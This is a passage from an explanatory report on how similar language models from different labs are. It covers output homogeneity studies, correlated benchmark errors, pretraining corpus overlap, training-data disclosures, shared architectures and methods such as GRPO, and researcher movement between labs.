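A request for a slogan or a poem has no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the responses are instead of counting errors. Similar writing is a weakness only when users need variety, such as when they consult several models to get more ideas.

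In the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Responses to the same request from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

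Some overlaps were word for word. Asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the study's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their responses seemed to form just two groups on a two-dimensional plot, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed this example by using a language model to identify what each response from 43 of the original models compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main groups. Time also produced unusually uniform responses. Among the twelve topics they tested on 15 newer models, it gave the least varied responses within single models and the third least varied when they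 pooled all the models.

Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally to using responses to unrelated requests as the baseline. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more alike than responses to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. They therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

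Part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. But the 61% figure comes from repeated responses by a single model, so while it is good evidence that models repeat themselves, it is much weaker evidence that models from different companies resemble each other.

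Neither team had usable human answers to the same requests. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, so people might favor it too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people using 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, usually with about three answers per prompt. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from different people. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average. The other eight all involved very small models whose non-English output was often incoherent.

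This is the best evidence so far that models resemble each other more than people do, but the difference is modest. The evidence comes from 23 open-weight models in five families, not from the leading proprietary models. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why a single model repeats itself, but did not report the same check for pairs of different models.

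### Do better models really err more alike?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar errors. If that is right, the overlap will grow as models improve. However, faults in the tests could produce the same pattern.

When a test question's official answer is wrong, accurate models tend to give the same correct answer and are all marked wrong, which counts as a shared error. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these questions make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

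Errors in a test's answer key can greatly increase how often models appear to make the same mistakes. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 3% of questions, and two models make real errors independently, choosing at random among the wrong options. If each model knows the true answer to 60% of questions, they give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 90%, that share rises to 73% and CAPA rises from 0.02 to 0.19, although the models share no real weakness in either case. A question with two defensible answers can have the same effect if good models all prefer the one that the key leaves out.

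The direct check is to remove mislabelled and ambiguous questions and measure the trend again. The main analyses by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues use the official answers unchanged. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. Wrong answer keys could still contribute to it, because they can affect easy questions too.

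The Colombian law test shows that expert review does not remove every bad question. Its reviewers edited 93% of the questions before approving them, but all 15 models missed the same five. Manrique and colleagues traced each of these misses to a feature of the question. Two questions had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Fourteen models missed another question, in which one option read "thirty percent (10%)".

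Wrong answer keys do not explain all shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that the average correlation between the errors in models' written verdicts was 0.28 on simple curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". It was 0.24 on TruthfulQA, which had the noisiest labels of the datasets they compared. If wrong labels were the main cause, the correlation should have been much lower on the curated statements. This comparison shows that models share real errors, but it doesn't test whether better models share more of them.

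The multiple-choice format can make shared errors look more common by one measure and less common by another. When two models are both wrong, they agree more often because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. But the format also hides questions that no model can solve, since with enough models at least one will probably guess correctly.

Chen demonstrated the second effect with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, none of 130 questions was missed by all 52 models. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five language models grade the free-form answers. All the models missed the same 10 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Some of those 10 may have become ambiguous without their options. The results for mathematics and code also show that shared failures don't depend on answer options.

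The evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence that this overlap increases with accuracy. Two large analyses found the increase, but both relied on multiple-choice tests, and mistakes in the answer keys alone would produce some of it.

### What company and architecture labels leave out

A regression on company and architecture cannot isolate the effect of any one channel. Two models from the same company may share pretraining data, a base model, post-training methods, contractors and staff, and the 6.6 points associated with sharing a company on the Hugging Face leaderboard could come from any of these. Architecture has the same problem, because two models with the same listed architecture may be adaptations of one base model and so share all of its pretraining.

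Goel and colleagues also studied models that aren't transformers, including Mamba, which replaces attention with another way of carrying information through the text. They concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. This is some evidence against the transformer being the main cause of shared errors, but developers can train Mamba models on much the same text as transformers.

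More accurate models also tend to be newer and larger, and their developers may have used more synthetic data or worked harder on the same benchmarks. Any of these factors could make the models' errors more alike, as could convergence.

The name of the company that released a model is not enough to establish where the model's ingredients came from, as the models from Google and Writer show. Jiang and colleagues suggested that shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic data might explain the similar writing they found, but they could not test either explanation because the companies keep their training details private.

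Even with perfect labels, a regression cannot estimate the effect of training on the same web pages if every lab does so, because that ingredient does not vary between pairs of models. The shared pages would raise the agreement of all pairs equally and become part of the baseline. The company estimate captures only what models from one company share beyond what all companies share. A small estimate could mean that shared ingredients hardly matter, or that rival companies share nearly as many of them as two teams in the same company do.

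## How far pretraining corpora overlap

The best evidence of how much web text the labs have in common comes from open corpora, whose makers publish both the text and the method. For closed models, labs publish only short descriptions of their training data.

### From a crawl to a corpus

Public corpora typically start from Common Crawl, as *GneissWeb* (2025) notes. Common Crawl releases its collection in snapshots, each from a new pass over part of the web. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how Nvidia turned 99 snapshots from 2013 to 2024 into an English corpus. The main steps are common to most such projects, though their order varies:

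1. Text extraction. A program removes menus, adverts and other clutter from each page and keeps the main text.
2. Language filtering. A small classifier keeps the pages in the languages the lab wants.
3. Deduplication. Another program finds groups of nearly identical pages and keeps one page from each.
4. Quality filtering. Fixed rules discard pages that are, for instance, very short or repetitive. A classifier then scores pages, and the lab keeps the best ones.
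5. Mixing. The lab adds text from other sources. In Nvidia's tests, 73% of the training text came from Common Crawl and the rest from code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia.

Developers can make different choices at each step. The table compares Nvidia's corpus with two other large English ones: FineWeb-Edu, from Hugging Face, and DCLM, from a group of universities and companies.

| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Nemotron-CC |
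|---|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | trafilatura | resiliparse | jusText |
| Training data for the quality classifiers | A model's ratings of educational value | Instructions with responses, and popular Reddit explanations | Two other models' ratings of educational value; also uses DCLM's classifier |
| Total tokens | 1.3 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Web tokens without near-duplicates | 0.2 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

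The choice of extractor changes which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran these three extractors on the same part of Common Crawl and applied DCLM's filters to each output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. Models trained on the three versions got similar scores on standard tests, though this doesn't show that they made the same errors.

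Quality classifiers also select largely different pages. Su and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to one snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. DCLM's classifier chose 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's chose. In a larger sample, DCLM's classifier rated about 11% of all text as high quality, so the overlap is roughly twice what it would be if the two classifiers' choices were unrelated.

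The labs' choices of training data for their classifiers are more alike. To train FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, as *EngGPT2* (2026) describes. Su and colleagues had two other models rate the same pages. If that sample has too few pages of some kind, all three resulting classifiers may judge such pages badly.

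### Measured overlap between open corpora

Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, combined four English corpora and removed the near-duplicates between them. They broke each document into overlapping 25-character sequences and counted two documents as near-duplicates if about 85% of their combined distinct sequences appeared in both. When documents from different corpora matched, they kept the one from the corpus they ranked highest.

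Deduplication across four corpora removed 13% of DCLM's tokens, which had near-duplicates in a larger, less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu. It also removed 20% of the Common Crawl part of Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, which matched text in at least one of the other three corpora. The total fell by about 11%.

These figures probably understate how many pages the corpora share. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM use different text extractors, so two versions of the same page may differ too much to count as near-duplicates.

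Overlap can be higher in languages with less text online. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, compared public corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. After removing near-duplicates, they had 178 billion tokens of Arabic, of which 54 billion (30%) came from documents that appeared in at least two corpora. The shares for Turkish and Hindi were 33% and 36%. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports even more overlap in Tamil, where 79% of the text sampled from the CC-100 corpus was already in other web crawls.

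Alrashed and Orabona treat agreement between corpora as a sign of quality, because independent teams chose to keep the same document. But the teams are not always independent. The largest Arabic overlap, 9.2 billion tokens, is between C4 and CulturaX, which draws partly on a multilingual version of C4. If labs used agreement to filter for quality, their corpora would become even more alike.

Researchers can also compare web addresses, which is faster than comparing text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) did both for two crawls of South Slavic websites and fitted the formula

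shared texts (%) = 1.35 + 1.22 × shared addresses (%)

By this formula, two corpora that share 20% of their addresses would share about 26% of their texts. Counting shared addresses therefore tends to underestimate overlap, for instance when the same text appears at two addresses.

Corpora from other kinds of sources overlap much less. *Common Corpus* (2025) compares a collection of openly licensed text with the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb, the corpus from which Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu, and reports that less than 2% of the pages appear in both. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic corpus in which 88% of documents had no match in three reference corpora.

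Models can have much of their training text in common even when most corpora overlap little, because developers can mix several corpora or download the same one. Agaram, a Tamil-first model, was trained on 68 datasets that include parts of DCLM, Nemotron-CC and the Dolma family, so it shares that exact text with any other model trained on the same files.

### One false statement in two pipelines

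Two corpora can contain the same false claim even if they have few pages in common. For example, a school website might have a clear, 3,000-character page about the history of the Great Wall of China that repeats, halfway through, the myth that the wall is visible from the Moon.

Both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM pipelines could easily keep this page. The sentence is in the main text, so trafilatura and resiliparse should both extract it. The page is in English and is neither very short nor repetitive, so it passes the language filter and the fixed rules. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages for educational value, which a history lesson has. DCLM's classifier favours text that, like this page, resembles popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Neither classifier checks whether a statement is true.

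Deduplication doesn't remove the myth either. If twenty websites copy the page word for word, one copy remains. Many other pages will repeat the myth in otherwise different text, and these don't count as near-duplicates. Suppose two pages, each 3,000 characters long, share only the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." The sentence has 49 characters, so it contains 25 sequences of 25 characters. Each page has 2,976 such sequences, so the pages share 25 of 5,927 distinct sequences, or 0.4%, far below the 85% at which Tokpanov and colleagues would remove one of them.

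A classifier may still reject any particular page. But if it keeps a proportion r of pages, chosen independently, the probability that it keeps at least one of n pages with the myth is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Two pretraining corpora can contain the same myth without sharing any page that repeats it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 8% of pages and DCLM's about 10%. If they selected pages independently, a myth on a single page would end up in both corpora only 0.8% of the time. A myth on 50 pages would end up in both about 98% of the time, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier would keep at least one of those pages 98.5% of the time and DCLM's 99.5%. There would still be a 67% chance that the corpora had none of the 50 pages in common.

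The example shows why page overlap is a poor guide to shared falsehoods, even though real classifiers don't choose pages at random. Whichever pages two labs keep, both are likely to collect a widely copied claim, but one or both may well miss a claim that appears on only one page.

Pages that correct the myth would pass the filters for the same reasons, so both models would also train on the corrections. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the models then repeat the myth.

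### What labs disclose about closed models

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model they release in Europe. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public text dataset, Common Crawl. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, and mentions specialized datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face without identifying them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists kinds of sources, such as public datasets and crawled pages, but names no dataset.

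According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, companies are asked on the official form to identify any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of one type, such as text. Common Crawl therefore probably exceeds 3% of the public text at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its actual share could be 5% or 95%. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that labs report on the form whether they used each kind of source but not how much of it, and that nobody audits the answers.

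AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. By early December 2026, AIAL had located 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+.

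*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall partly reflects changes to the measures and the set of companies, but some companies also withheld information they had previously published. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Training data was among the topics companies revealed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models.

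### What makes closed corpora more or less alike

Each lab has text that its rivals don't. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, unless users opt out. Its partnerships can also include archives that aren't public. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and may add data from its employees' use of internal models. It also lists "acquired physical texts" as a source, which it would have had to scan.

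The labs' own crawlers may also visit different sites. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) found that two large news collections shared only 5.4% of their news sources in the first half of 2023. Only six websites were among the 100 most frequent in both collections. The articles may overlap more than the websites, because many news sites reprint the same agency reports.

Differences in language probably reduce the overlap further. English is by far the most common language in Common Crawl, and labs in China have good reason to add Chinese text from other sources. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they add. AIAL gave DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

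Licensing can make corpora more or less alike. An exclusive license gives one lab text that others lack, but publishers can also sell the same text to several labs. In 2024, for example, Reddit agreed to give both Google and OpenAI access to its posts. In 2025, it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' comments. A deal doesn't prove that a lab trained on the text, though, because OpenAI's partnerships may only allow it to show a partner's content to users.

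Blocking crawlers has a similarly mixed effect on overlap. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers respect such blocks. New crawls become more alike when a site blocks every crawler, because they all lose the same pages, but less alike when it admits only one company's crawler or sells access to one company.

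Published text written by models also makes corpora more alike. OpenAI's crawled data runs to May 2026 and Anthropic's to July 2026, so both companies were still crawling the web long after chatbot answers became common there. A false claim from one lab's model can therefore enter a rival's corpus even if nobody chose to train on that model's outputs. The amount of web text written by models is hard to measure because detection programs make mistakes and people edit what models produce.

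Chatbot-written text may do well in quality filtering, since it often reads like a lesson or a clear explanation. *Web Crawler Restrictions* reports that the share of FineWeb's tokens that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Chatbot-written text could have contributed to this rise, but so could changes in the websites that Common Crawl visits.

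Researchers can often check directly whether open models share a source. In its training summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) names the model's text datasets, including FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus that anyone can download. If Apertus and another open model repeat the same false claim, a researcher can search both corpora for the claim and count the pages that contain it.

The records show that OpenAI and Anthropic both trained closed models on text from Common Crawl, but not which pages they kept or how many times they trained each model on them. Both corpora probably contain most of the falsehoods that are widely copied, because even two quite different filters would be likely to keep some copy of each. There is no similar reason to presume that the corpora share a claim found on only a few pages.

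## How model designs, training methods and staff move between labs

Labs that release their models' weights usually publish their designs too. Their reports show that developers in China, Europe and South Korea openly reuse each other's designs, often within a year. Training methods spread through the same reports, and probably also through staff who move between labs.

### What the published designs have in common

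Nearly every leading open-weight model is a decoder-only transformer, in which one stack of layers takes in the text so far and predicts the next token. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are structurally to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the differences are inside the layers. The table compares seven models in order of release.

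| Model | Developer and date | Attention | Weights used per token | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, April 2025 | Grouped-query, partly local | 4.3% | 202,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | Grouped-query, partly local | 4.4% | 201,000 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI, February 2026 | Latent, sparse | 5.4% | 155,000 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba, February 2026 | Three linear layers per grouped-query layer | 4.3% | 248,000 |
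| Gemma 4 31B | Google, April 2026 | Grouped-query, partly local | 100% | 262,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Latent-style, compressed | 3.1% | 129,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | Three linear layers per latent layer | 3.7% | 164,000 |

All of these except Gemma 4 31B are mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer is made up of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The six models range from 117 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, yet all use between 3% and 5.5% of their weights for each token. Copying may explain some of this similarity, but every lab also faces the same trade-off between quality and the cost of running a model.

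The attention column varies more. To process a new token, attention compares it with a stored record of the earlier ones, and in a long document that record takes up a great deal of memory. Labs reduce it in several ways:

- Grouped-query attention lets several of a layer's parallel attention units, called heads, share one record.
- Latent attention stores a compressed record.
- Local, or sliding-window, attention limits some layers to recent tokens.
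- Sparse attention uses a small scoring network to choose which earlier tokens to draw on.
- Linear attention and state-space layers, such as Mamba, replace the record with a running summary of fixed size.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the types of attention used in 138 entries in an online gallery of published designs. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives account for 96 entries and latent attention for 36. Linear or recurrent layers appear in 32, and all of these except xLSTM 7B also keep some ordinary attention. The counts are only a rough guide to the industry, because the gallery often lists several versions of one model and its curator chose what to include.

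Attention on its own takes little account of word order. Most models therefore use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates a token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position. The model cards in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* show labs moving away from using RoPE in every layer. Recent models from Meta, Cohere and Reflection AI use it in the layers that attend only to nearby text, and use no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3 and Solar Open 2, from the South Korean company Upstage, omit RoPE from all their ordinary attention layers.

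Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square. Many labs apply it only before each part of a layer, while Google's Gemma models also apply it afterwards. Attention scores can still grow too large during training. Alibaba, Google and MiniMax solved this by normalizing the vectors that produce the scores, while Zhipu AI changed GLM-5's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

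The tokenizer divides text into tokens before the network processes it. The seven vocabularies in the table differ in size, so these models must split at least some words differently. But smaller developers sometimes reuse a tokenizer. Datology's XL research model combines the layer design of Alibaba's Qwen3 with DeepSeek's tokenizer. Reflection AI's Beam has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the same number as Qwen2.5-Coder, which suggests but doesn't prove that it uses Alibaba's tokenizer. A lab that reuses a tokenizer also inherits any awkward splits of rare words or numbers.

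### Borrowed designs and new ones

Labs have copied new designs from DeepSeek more than from any other developer. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how Moonshot AI openly based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture and enlarged it to a trillion weights. Of the 14 gallery entries that use DeepSeek's form of sparse attention, 13 come from other developers, including Zhipu AI, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and the French company Mistral.

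Labs often modify what they borrow. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's technical report, explains that DeepSeek's latent attention at first performed worse than grouped-query attention with Zhipu's existing optimizer, so the engineers adapted the optimizer. They also cut the number of attention heads by a third and made each head wider, because DeepSeek had chosen its head count to suit a particular Nvidia chip.

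Some recent models, though still transformers, depart more clearly from the standard design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name with a 20-layer encoder followed by a 20-layer decoder, so that most of a long prompt can skip full processing by the decoder. In October and November 2026, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Zhipu AI each released a model that runs some of its layers two or three times per token.

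A lab that copies a design could also copy its weaknesses. In the versions from Mistral, Tencent and Moonshot, sparse attention draws on at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, out of up to a million. A model may therefore miss a detail that its scoring network ranks too low. But each lab trains its own scoring network, so models with the same design could miss different details.

Much less is public about the closed models that lead most rankings. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes a mixture-of-experts transformer but doesn't give the number of layers or experts. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI identified the model as a transformer but withheld its size and other details of its architecture. Anthropic doesn't publish the size or attention type of its Claude models. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are open-weight, show which designs those companies know well, but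 the companies' closed models may be quite different.

### How one training method spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which means that it trains a model on scores for the model's own attempts. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The usual method at the time, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO avoids that cost by comparing attempts with each other. The model responds to one prompt several times, a grader gives each response i a reward rᵢ, and the training program computes

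Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The program then makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

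Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models in September 2024, seven months after DeepSeek's paper. The method became much better known in January 2025, when DeepSeek reported using it to train the reasoning model R1. Mistral used a modified version for its Magistral models in June 2025, and the makers of Olmo 3 used another that November. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. Raschka records that Cisco also used GRPO to train a small model for finding security flaws, released in July 2026.

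GRPO could give separately built models the same weakness. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, the rewards are equal, every advantage A is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If several labs use GRPO on similar problems, their models may therefore fail to learn the same hard ones. Other methods that reward only correct answers also have trouble with problems the model never solves.

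In March 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found a flaw in the original GRPO formula. It averages the training signal over the tokens in each response, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, which encourages long wrong answers. A lab that copied the formula would have copied this bias too. The Olmo 3 team changed the averaging, so two labs can both use GRPO without their models sharing the flaw.

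Labs have also settled on similar ways of combining specialist models. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists separately, then used them as teachers for a single model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. Both companies used their own models as teachers, so they had the method in common rather than a rival's outputs.

DeepSeek's rivals adopt its methods, and DeepSeek also adopts methods developed elsewhere. It trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that independent researchers published in 2024 and Moonshot then adapted for large models.

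### How long adoption takes

Release dates give a rough idea of how fast such advances spread. The table lists five advances that DeepSeek or Moonshot published, each with an early model from another developer that used it. For the four designs, that model is the earliest such example in Raschka's gallery.

| Advance | Published | Used elsewhere | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
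| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | Solar Open 2, July 2026 | 9 months |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry information between layers | DeepSeek, January 2026 | Motif 3 Beta, July 2026 | 7 months |
| Heavily compressed attention | DeepSeek, April 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash, November 2026 | 6 months |

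The adopting lab must have chosen the method some time before it released the model, so the decisions came sooner than these figures suggest. But the table includes only advances that other labs took up, and it lists an early adopter for each. A typical lab probably takes longer, and many published ideas never spread.

The dates are also weak evidence about closed labs, which can adopt a published method without telling anyone. Closed labs' own methods are harder to copy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts a Financial Times report that in 2025 DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. As labs publish less, staff who move between them become a more important way for unpublished methods to spread.

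### Where staff go

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (reported in Fortune, 2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

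Those ratios show the direction of movement but not its size, since 8 to 1 could mean eight people and one or 800 and 100. They also partly reflect growth, because a fast-growing company attracts more people from everywhere. SignalFire's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no figures for moves between labs. It finds that the labs' mix of jobs is becoming more like that of large technology companies, but this concerns departments such as sales, marketing and design rather than how the labs train models.

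More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. According to Nolan, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind still hired about two people for every one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

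Zeki also reported that specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki described this as a net loss, but the percentages don't establish one. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left over the year, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Either way, many people who know how DeepMind builds language models now work for its competitors.

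Recruitment has become more aggressive. In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to staff a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who hadn't received offers.

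In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Shazeer's career shows how hard it is to separate the influence of people from that of papers. In 2017, he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer and another on mixture-of-experts layers, and in 2019 he proposed the forerunner of grouped-query attention. Rival labs had used all three ideas for years before he joined OpenAI. A move like his can spread only what his former employer had kept private, such as failed experiments and the details of how it prepares data.

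Former employees of established labs have also founded many of the newer ones. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in 2024, and David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

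### What the law allows people to take with them

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their rivals have their headquarters, treats nearly all such agreements as void. Since January 2024, state law has applied this rule even to agreements that employees signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore move directly from one lab to another. British courts may enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, and DeepMind has reportedly used such agreements to stop some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year.

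California's rule doesn't let people take confidential code or documents, which trade-secret law protects. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say companies are increasingly using trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees.

Trade secret suits over departing employees can be hard to win. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken secrets, including source code for the chatbot Grok, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the next on June 15. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation during recruitment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). She dismissed the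 case with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claims again.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, also over trade secrets, and OpenAI countersued on November 27. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined the company. The dispute is about consumer devices, so it isn't evidence that methods for training language models moved between them.

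The xAI ruling also leaves open whether anything useful moved between the labs. An engineer who remembers that a certain way of filtering data didn't work can avoid it at the next job without taking any files. Such knowledge rarely leaves a record that a court or researcher could examine.

### Whether this movement makes models fail alike

No published study links a staff move, or one lab's adoption of another's method, to a measured increase in shared errors.

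New labs can also make models more varied. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab had worked at OpenAI, but their first large model, Inkling, differs from the design OpenAI published for gpt-oss. Inkling learns its own adjustment for the distance between tokens, whereas gpt-oss uses RoPE. It also adds small filters that mix neighboring tokens. Some researchers leave a lab because they want to work differently. Former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the company's focus on products had displaced the open-ended research they had joined to do.

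Reflection AI's founders came from Google DeepMind, and its Beam model shares two design details with Google's Gemma 2, from 2024. Both models normalize before and after each part of a layer, and both limit their final scores to 30. But Google had published both details, so Reflection's engineers could have learned them without working at Google.

Competition also encourages different designs. Alibaba, MiniMax, Meituan and StepFun have each built their own form of sparse attention, although DeepSeek's was freely available. Most of these designs are meant to reduce the computing resources needed to process long inputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, needs only 10% of the attention memory of its predecessor, V3.2, on an input of a million tokens. Designs that save memory may have little effect on the mistakes a model makes.

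Some existing models could help test whether sharing a design leads models to make similar errors. Soofi S, a German-English model, uses the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but was trained on its developers' own mixture of data. If the two models' errors were no more alike than those of other pairs with similar accuracy, that would suggest a shared architecture has little effect. Greater similarity could come from either the architecture or web text that appears in both models' training data.

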